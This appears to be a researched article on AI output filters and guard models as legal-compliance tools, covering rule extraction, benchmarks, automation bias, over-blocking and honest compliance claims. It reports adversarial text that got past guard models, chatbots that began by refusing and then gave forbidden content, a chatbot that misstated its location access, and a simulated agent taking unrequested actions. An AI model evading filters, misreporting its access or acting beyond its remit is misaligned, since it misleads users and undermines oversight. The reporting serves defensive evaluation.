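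| Project | Starting point | What it tests | What it discards before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodes and Singer | Company specifications, regulation and guidance | Obligations that one response can break | Duties of firms, committees and record systems; rules about prohibited content |
| Datla and colleagues | Laws, a risk framework and a company standard | Rules checkable from a system's input and output | Rules that need other evidence, such as logs, settings or documents |
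| Kang and colleagues | In finance and law, mostly reports and professional guidance | Requests for help with misconduct | Routine compliance |
| Choi and colleagues | Lists written for eight invented companies | Whether a chatbot answers or refuses | The legal work of deciding what belongs on the lists |

### From HIPAA's text to three rules

Datla and colleagues' software divides a document into paragraphs and looks for those that seem to contain obligations. A language model turns each obligation into a record with separate fields for the people it binds, its conditions, its exceptions and the requirement itself. A second model looks for faults, and a third makes small repairs. After removing duplicates, the software labels each rule as testable or not and lists the evidence a test would need, such as a log, a configuration file or a person's attestation. Only testable rules that list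 the system's input and output as evidence receive example prompts.

The software marked few rules as checkable from input and output. It marked 31 of the 77 distinct rules (40%) it produced from HIPAA's Privacy Rule, 7 of 140 from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, and 7 of 117 from the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. It marked none of the 51 rules from Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which set requirements for high-risk systems, although it classed a third of them as testable by some means.

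The Carnegie Mellon group estimated that software could enforce about a fifth of its HIPAA clauses unaided. That share is probably too high for an output filter. One of the rules that Datla and colleagues later enforced with an output filter was to use protected health information only as HIPAA permits, which depends on the recipient and the purpose.

The software also missed some obligations, producing a matching rule for about 76% of the passages that people had marked in HIPAA and 55% of those in the AI Act. Datla and colleagues list "softened or dropped qualifiers" among its recurring errors, along with blurred distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall". Processing HIPAA cost about $4 and took no more than an hour, compared with an estimated six to ten hours of a person's time. A hospital could reasonably use the software to prepare a first draft for a lawyer to correct.

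The researchers turned three rules from HIPAA into output filters to see whether the rules changed a chatbot's behaviour. One rule banned the use of genetic information in insurance underwriting, and another required the disclosure of payments for marketing. On 60 prompts, a third of them harmless and the rest designed to hide or combine forbidden requests, the filters reduced the violation rate from 34% to 5%. The researchers do not report how many useful answers the filters blocked, and a filter that blocked everything would have reduced the rate to zero. The test also covered only three of the 77 rules.

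### Finance and law without routine compliance

For the Poly-Guard dataset, Kang and colleagues extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents. The dataset is unrelated to PolyGuard, the multilingual guard model that scored poorly on FinGuard's benchmark.

Its five sources for finance are reports from FINRA, the US Treasury, the Alan Turing Institute, the OECD and the Financial Stability Institute. None is a binding rule like FINRA's Rule 2210. For law, the researchers used seven guidance documents, including the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512.

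The instructions for extracting rules narrowed this material further. A language model had to find ways someone could misuse AI for a malicious, illegal or unethical act, and write each as a sentence beginning "LLMs should not". In finance, it had to ignore routine compliance, such as suitability disclosures and know-your-customer checks. In law, it had to ignore billing ethics, standards of competence and advice against pasting client data into AI tools, which excluded most of the guidance for lawyers in Formal Opinion 512. The dataset keeps bans on helping with acts such as forging evidence or coaching a witness to lie. FinGuard's developers similarly turned duties on banks into bans on helping people break them.

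For each rule, the researchers generated five malicious requests and five harmless ones, then reworded the malicious requests to sound beneficial. Of the 19 guard models they ran on the dataset, IBM's Granite Guardian 3B did best on finance, with 86% recall and an F1 of 0.90. On law, it had 74% recall and an F1 of 0.80. Google's smaller ShieldGemma caught none of the violations in either field.

Llama Guard 2 caught 83% of the violations in finance, but its F1 was only 0.65. If half the examples are violations, a filter that flagged every example would score 0.67. The harmless requests therefore make the dataset a useful test of false alarms as well as recall.

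The researchers also took examples that the five strongest guard models had all caught and added text designed to evade detection. In finance, this defeated the larger version of Granite Guardian 84% of the time and another model, WildGuard, 4% of the time. These comparisons are useful to a bank worried about customers seeking help with fraud. But Granite Guardian's high score doesn't show that it can detect a fund description that omits the charges, because the extraction instructions exclude ordinary duties of disclosure.

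### Company lists of permitted and forbidden topics

Choi and colleagues avoided having to extract rules from law by writing the policies themselves. For each of eight invented companies, they listed what its chatbot may and may not do. The healthcare company's chatbot may give clinic locations but may not diagnose symptoms or adjust doses. None of the companies provides legal services.

A real company would have to do legal work before it could write such lists, and some entries leave that work to the filter. For example, the financial company forbids "any guidance constituting investment recommendations under securities law". To apply this rule, a filter would have to classify responses by the legal meaning of "investment recommendations", which the content policy should have defined.

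Language models generated 5,920 queries from the lists. Some are plainly allowed or forbidden. Others are allowed but resemble forbidden ones, or are forbidden but disguised. In one allowed query, a user describes a colleague who has collapsed clutching their chest but asks only for contact details, namely the emergency cardiac unit's number and which entrance to use.

The researchers gave each chatbot its company's policy as instructions. They then added a filter that used a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to check queries before the chatbot saw them. The table shows how often GPT-5 responded correctly:

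| Type of query | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly allowed | 99.8% | 94.7% |
| Allowed, but resembling a forbidden query | 96.6% | 37.2% |
| Plainly forbidden | 13.0% | 96.7% |
| Forbidden, but disguised | 3.3% | 54.2% |

The filter stopped nearly all the obvious violations and about half of the disguised ones, but it also stopped most of the lawful queries that looked suspicious. The other four models tested with the filter had similar results. A hospital that installed it might prevent many improvised diagnoses but also block answers to people asking where the cardiac unit is.

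The scores without the filter may understate GPT-5's performance, because a response to a forbidden query counts as correct only if the chatbot explicitly refuses. A harmless general answer could therefore count as a failure. Training can also help. After a model trained on seven of the companies, its success on disguised forbidden queries for the eighth rose from zero to about 60%.

An output filter might have caught some violations that the query filter missed, because it checks the chatbot's reply. It would have to check the whole reply, because in over 60% of the failures by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on disguised queries, the chatbot began by refusing and then supplied the forbidden content.

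## Whether passing a filter creates false assurance

A filter that reliably enforces a few rules can still make people too confident that the other rules are being followed. People may infer from its name that it checks more than it does, or read its test score as a compliance rate. Staff may review replies less carefully because the filter exists. A regulator or court may accept it as proof that the company took care. Experiments provide good evidence that software can weaken human judgment, though few of them involve output filters. The evidence for the other three problems is more limited or comes from older areas of law.

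### Names that promise too much

The "hipaa-compliance" policy in LiteLLM's example checked only for personal identifiers. A hospital manager who knows only that the policy is active might assume it covers HIPAA's other duties.

The label "safe" is vague too, because products define it differently. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three guard models on 257,210 sentences that four filters for cleaning training data had passed. Each guard model flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them, or 1.5% to 4.2%. About two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of those from another model, MD-Judge, concerned toxic or biased language. A pass from one product is therefore weak evidence of how another would label the same text.

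*AI Guardrails Are Not Enough* (Posniewski, Maietta and Burt, 2026) describes a chatbot that told users it had no access to their precise location. When a user asked for directions to a nearby restaurant, it gave directions starting from a location inferred from the user's IP address. A "sensitive information" filter that searches for patterns such as account numbers would have passed the directions.

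The legal scholar Ari Waldman, who has studied companies that sell privacy software, argues in *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection* that their products build in particular interpretations of the law and that the public can hardly ever see how the designers arrived at them. A filter's vendor could reduce this problem by publishing the filter's content policy and the legal duties it leaves out.

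A misleading label can itself break the law. The European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmark for "verified accounts" deceived users, according to *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026). We can't infer from the fine how often buyers misread filter names, but a researcher could find out by asking compliance staff which duties they think a named policy covers.

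### Test scores and compliance rates

A filter with 90% recall does not make a chatbot 90% compliant. The share of violations among the replies that reach users also depends on how many the chatbot writes in the first place. If π is the share of all replies that break the policy, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then among the replies that the filter passes

share that break the policy = π(1−r) / (π(1−r) + (1−π)(1−f))

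The table applies this to a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate:

| Replies that break the policy | Compliant replies without the filter | Compliant replies after filtering | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 2% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.9% | 15% |
| 20% | 80% | 97.4% | 82% |

In the first case, a company with no filter could truthfully advertise 99.9% compliance with its policy. None of these percentages includes violations the policy doesn't cover.

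Two filters with similar scores can also perform differently in practice. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tests software that looks for factual errors in academic peer reviews, where 4.8% of the comments contained one. The software and a simpler method based on GPT-5.5 had similar AUROC scores, which measure how well a checker ranks errors above correct items. But among the 5% of comments each ranked most suspicious, the software found errors two to three times as often as random selection would, while the simpler method did little better than chance. A compliance team that could read only 5% of a chatbot's replies would need to know about this difference.

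Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. A settlement in September 2024 requires the company to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure in its marketing. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, and the settlement did not establish the true rate.

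### Less careful review

The FDA worries about automation bias in software for doctors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias includes missing problems the software did not flag. Of the errors automation bias causes, this one matters most for an output filter, because a reviewer may trust a "pass". But most experiments measure how often people follow bad advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

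Training may not prevent people from relying on incorrect model output. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. Half received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and the other half received the advice without those errors. Diagnostic accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower in the group that received the errors.

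Software can improve people's decisions overall and still make them more likely to accept its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, then reconsider after seeing an AI's answer with citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

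Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support in the citations for the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it. These groups are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so the experiment does not prove that the citations changed their minds. A "passed compliance check" label might similarly lead users to accept a wrong reply because they assume someone has already verified it.

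Other studies found much weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was weaker when experts did tasks like those in their jobs. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, physicians' notes did not detectably differ whether or not they received a chatbot's report. Reviewers can also be sceptical. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people checking AI-generated video advertisements rejected 153 of 187 warnings about pronunciation.

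The experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues is closer to compliance work. They asked 450 people in Germany to choose the legal provision that a social media post broke. When an AI suggested a single wrong provision and explained its choice, 46% of participants still chose correctly. When it instead gave arguments for and against several provisions, 74% chose correctly, even though the arguments favoured the same wrong one. A filter could use the second format for uncertain cases, though decisions would probably take longer. When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with the arguments and 204 with the single suggestion.

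Two other studies examine what happens when a check becomes part of people's routine. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated AI agent that sometimes took actions nobody had requested. People who first set standing rules for the agent blocked 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than people who only approved or refused each action. Most of the rules told the agent to ask first, and the people who set them then approved most of the unrequested actions. Having a policy may have made them less careful, but the interfaces also differed in other ways.

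In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality.

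Even a useful filter can therefore leave a company worse off. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of violations without a filter. If a filter has recall r and the reviewer catches a share k of the violations it passes, then together they catch

r + (1 − r)k

| Filter's recall | Reviewer stays careful (k = 80%) | Reviewer relaxes (k = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 94% |
| 25% | 85% | 55% |
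| 0% | 80% | 40% |

A strong filter benefits the company even if the reviewer relaxes. At 25% recall, which ShieldGemma reached on unsafe financial replies, a relaxed reviewer with the filter does worse than a careful reviewer alone. The last row covers duties the filter cannot check, such as whether a fund suits the customer, so any loss of the reviewer's attention lets more violations through.

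None of these studies measures k for an output filter. An experimenter could give all compliance staff the same set of replies with planted violations, tell half the staff that a filter had passed the replies, and count the violations each group misses.

### What courts and regulators accept

In *When Organizations Rule*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues analysed a random sample of 1,024 US federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated merely because it had compliance measures, such as grievance procedures and antiharassment policies. Judges were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little power, or when they had to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly.

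*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on these measures uncritically. This doesn't prove that the measures decided the cases, because a judge who already favoured the employer might have cited them as support.

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, argues that companies treat training sessions, audits and paper trails as if they were actual privacy protection. His evidence comes from interviews, product demonstrations and industry material, so it shows how this happens better than how common it is. An output filter could easily be treated the same way, because a company can more easily show a judge the filter's log than show that its advice was suitable.

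Some recent decisions have been less favourable to companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website and that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. A British Columbia tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to compensate him. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its site and had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate.

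Disclaimers are also at issue in the pending cases against Character.AI and OpenAI. None of these cases tests how much weight a court would give to a filter with good results on realistic replies. FINRA expects firms to test their automated supervision tools, and the US Department of Justice similarly tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's compliance programme works in practice. A company could help answer that question with its filter's test results, but not merely by showing that it had bought one.

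### The critics' case and the reply

Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that companies mistake filters for a complete way to manage legal risk, and that a company relying only on filters "may just be managing appearances". Filters run on every reply, so they have to be fast and cheap, which favours word lists and broad categories of harm. But legal liability often depends on context, such as whether plausible medical guidance is wrong for the person who receives it.

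All three work for Luminos.AI, which sells software for testing AI systems against legal standards, and their longer article ends by promoting that software. They support their case with examples from clients but give no measured error rates. In one example, a chatbot that advised consumers had a filter to ensure that its advice came from an approved database. The filter worked, but some of the advice was potentially dangerous for particular users, given what they had told the chatbot.

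Their description fits the simplest filters better than guard models that read a long policy or learn from regulations. Their remedy, testing systems against more than 100 provisions based on law, has some of the same limits, because someone still has to translate each law into a test and supply the relevant facts. But their central criticism does not depend on what they sell, and they accept that companies should use filters as a first line of defence.

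Supporters can reply that a filter should be compared with what the company would otherwise do. Datla and colleagues' HIPAA filters sharply reduced violations in a small test. Companies can also use a log of what a filter flagged to find recurring faults. Sondag, a privacy lawyer at the software company Intuit, argues in the opinion article *Governance isn't the brake, it's the engine* for building compliance into AI systems through "policy-as-code", or rules that software can enforce.

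A filter can also direct human review, which many sector rules require. Suppose a chatbot sends 10,000 replies a day, 100 of them unlawful, and staff have time to read 500. They would find about five violations by choosing replies at random. If a filter flags 500 replies and one in ten of those is unlawful, they could find 50.

Reviewing every AI-written message takes a lot of staff time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live hospital pilots nearly always had to edit AI-written drafts, and that time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, which found that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. Hospitals that promise careful review of every message may therefore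 not have enough staff time to do it.

### When blocking breaks a duty

If a company responds by blocking more messages, it may break laws that require it to communicate. For example, a filter that holds a denial letter for too long could make a lender miss the deadline for sending it. A brokerage's filter could delete "You could lose everything you invest" because it sounds alarming, leaving a message that mentions only the benefits.

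Amer and colleagues argue against assuming that over-blocking is harmless, since a blocked reply may contain a warning or a remedy. They present this as a risk to assess and do not document a filter that caused such harm. They recommend letting people contest refusals as well as replies that the filter passed. Users can't easily contest a refusal if they never learn what the filter removed.

Some guard models block far too many acceptable requests. On one set of legal requests in the dataset from Kang and colleagues, the average false positive rate was 90% for Llama Guard 2 and 63% for Llama Guard 4. Both versions of ShieldGemma had a rate of zero, but the smaller one also caught no violations in law, so a low false positive rate is not enough to recommend a filter.

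*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Giving them detailed rules and the reasons for those rules, instead of bare category names, reduced excessive flagging and brought the models closer to human judgments. This supports including a law's exceptions in the content policy, if the product has room for them.

### What an honest compliance claim would contain

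Amer and colleagues recommend that any assurance about a filter identify the policy it enforces, the outputs it covers, the evidence for its performance, its known exclusions and the people who can respond when something goes wrong. A company could put this in a table that links each legal duty to a control. Here are three rows for a hospital chatbot that sends 10,000 replies a day, with invented error rates:

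| Duty | Control | What the filter cannot check | Errors at realistic rates | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose patient information only as HIPAA permits | Login and care-team check before the model opens a record; filter holds replies that mention another patient | Purpose, paper authorisations and who is at the keyboard | 4 violations a day. At 90% recall, about one gets through every two or three days. The filter also holds 100 lawful replies a day. | Privacy officer |
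| Do not imply that the chatbot is a licensed clinician | Guard model reads the reply, the user's last message and the chatbot's profile | Advertisements, and whether a doctor approved a letter | 10 violations a day. At 95% recall, one gets through every two days. The filter also blocks 20 lawful replies a day. | Chief medical officer |
| Give patients copies of their records on time | Request queue with deadlines and a weekly check by staff | The whole duty | 2 of last quarter's 300 requests were late | Head of medical records |

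The first row depends on more than a correct password, because a parent may use a teenager's account. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of GPT-4 on portal messages about patients aged 12 to 17. When someone other than the patient had written the message, the model recognised this 76% of the time. In fewer than 1% of cases, it disclosed confidential information that nobody had requested. A hospital could give parents separate accounts so that the chatbot would not have to guess from the wording who was writing.

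The full table would also list duties the hospital has no filter for, such as signing agreements with vendors, notifying patients of breaches and determining whether the chatbot is a medical device. Each owner should be a named person with the time, information and authority to change the policy or switch the chatbot off.

The hospital should report how many violations it used to test the filter. If the filter caught 57 of 60 planted licence claims, its measured recall would be 95%, but its true recall on similar claims could plausibly be between 86% and 99%. To be 95% confident that recall was at least 95%, the hospital would need the filter to catch all of about 60 planted claims.
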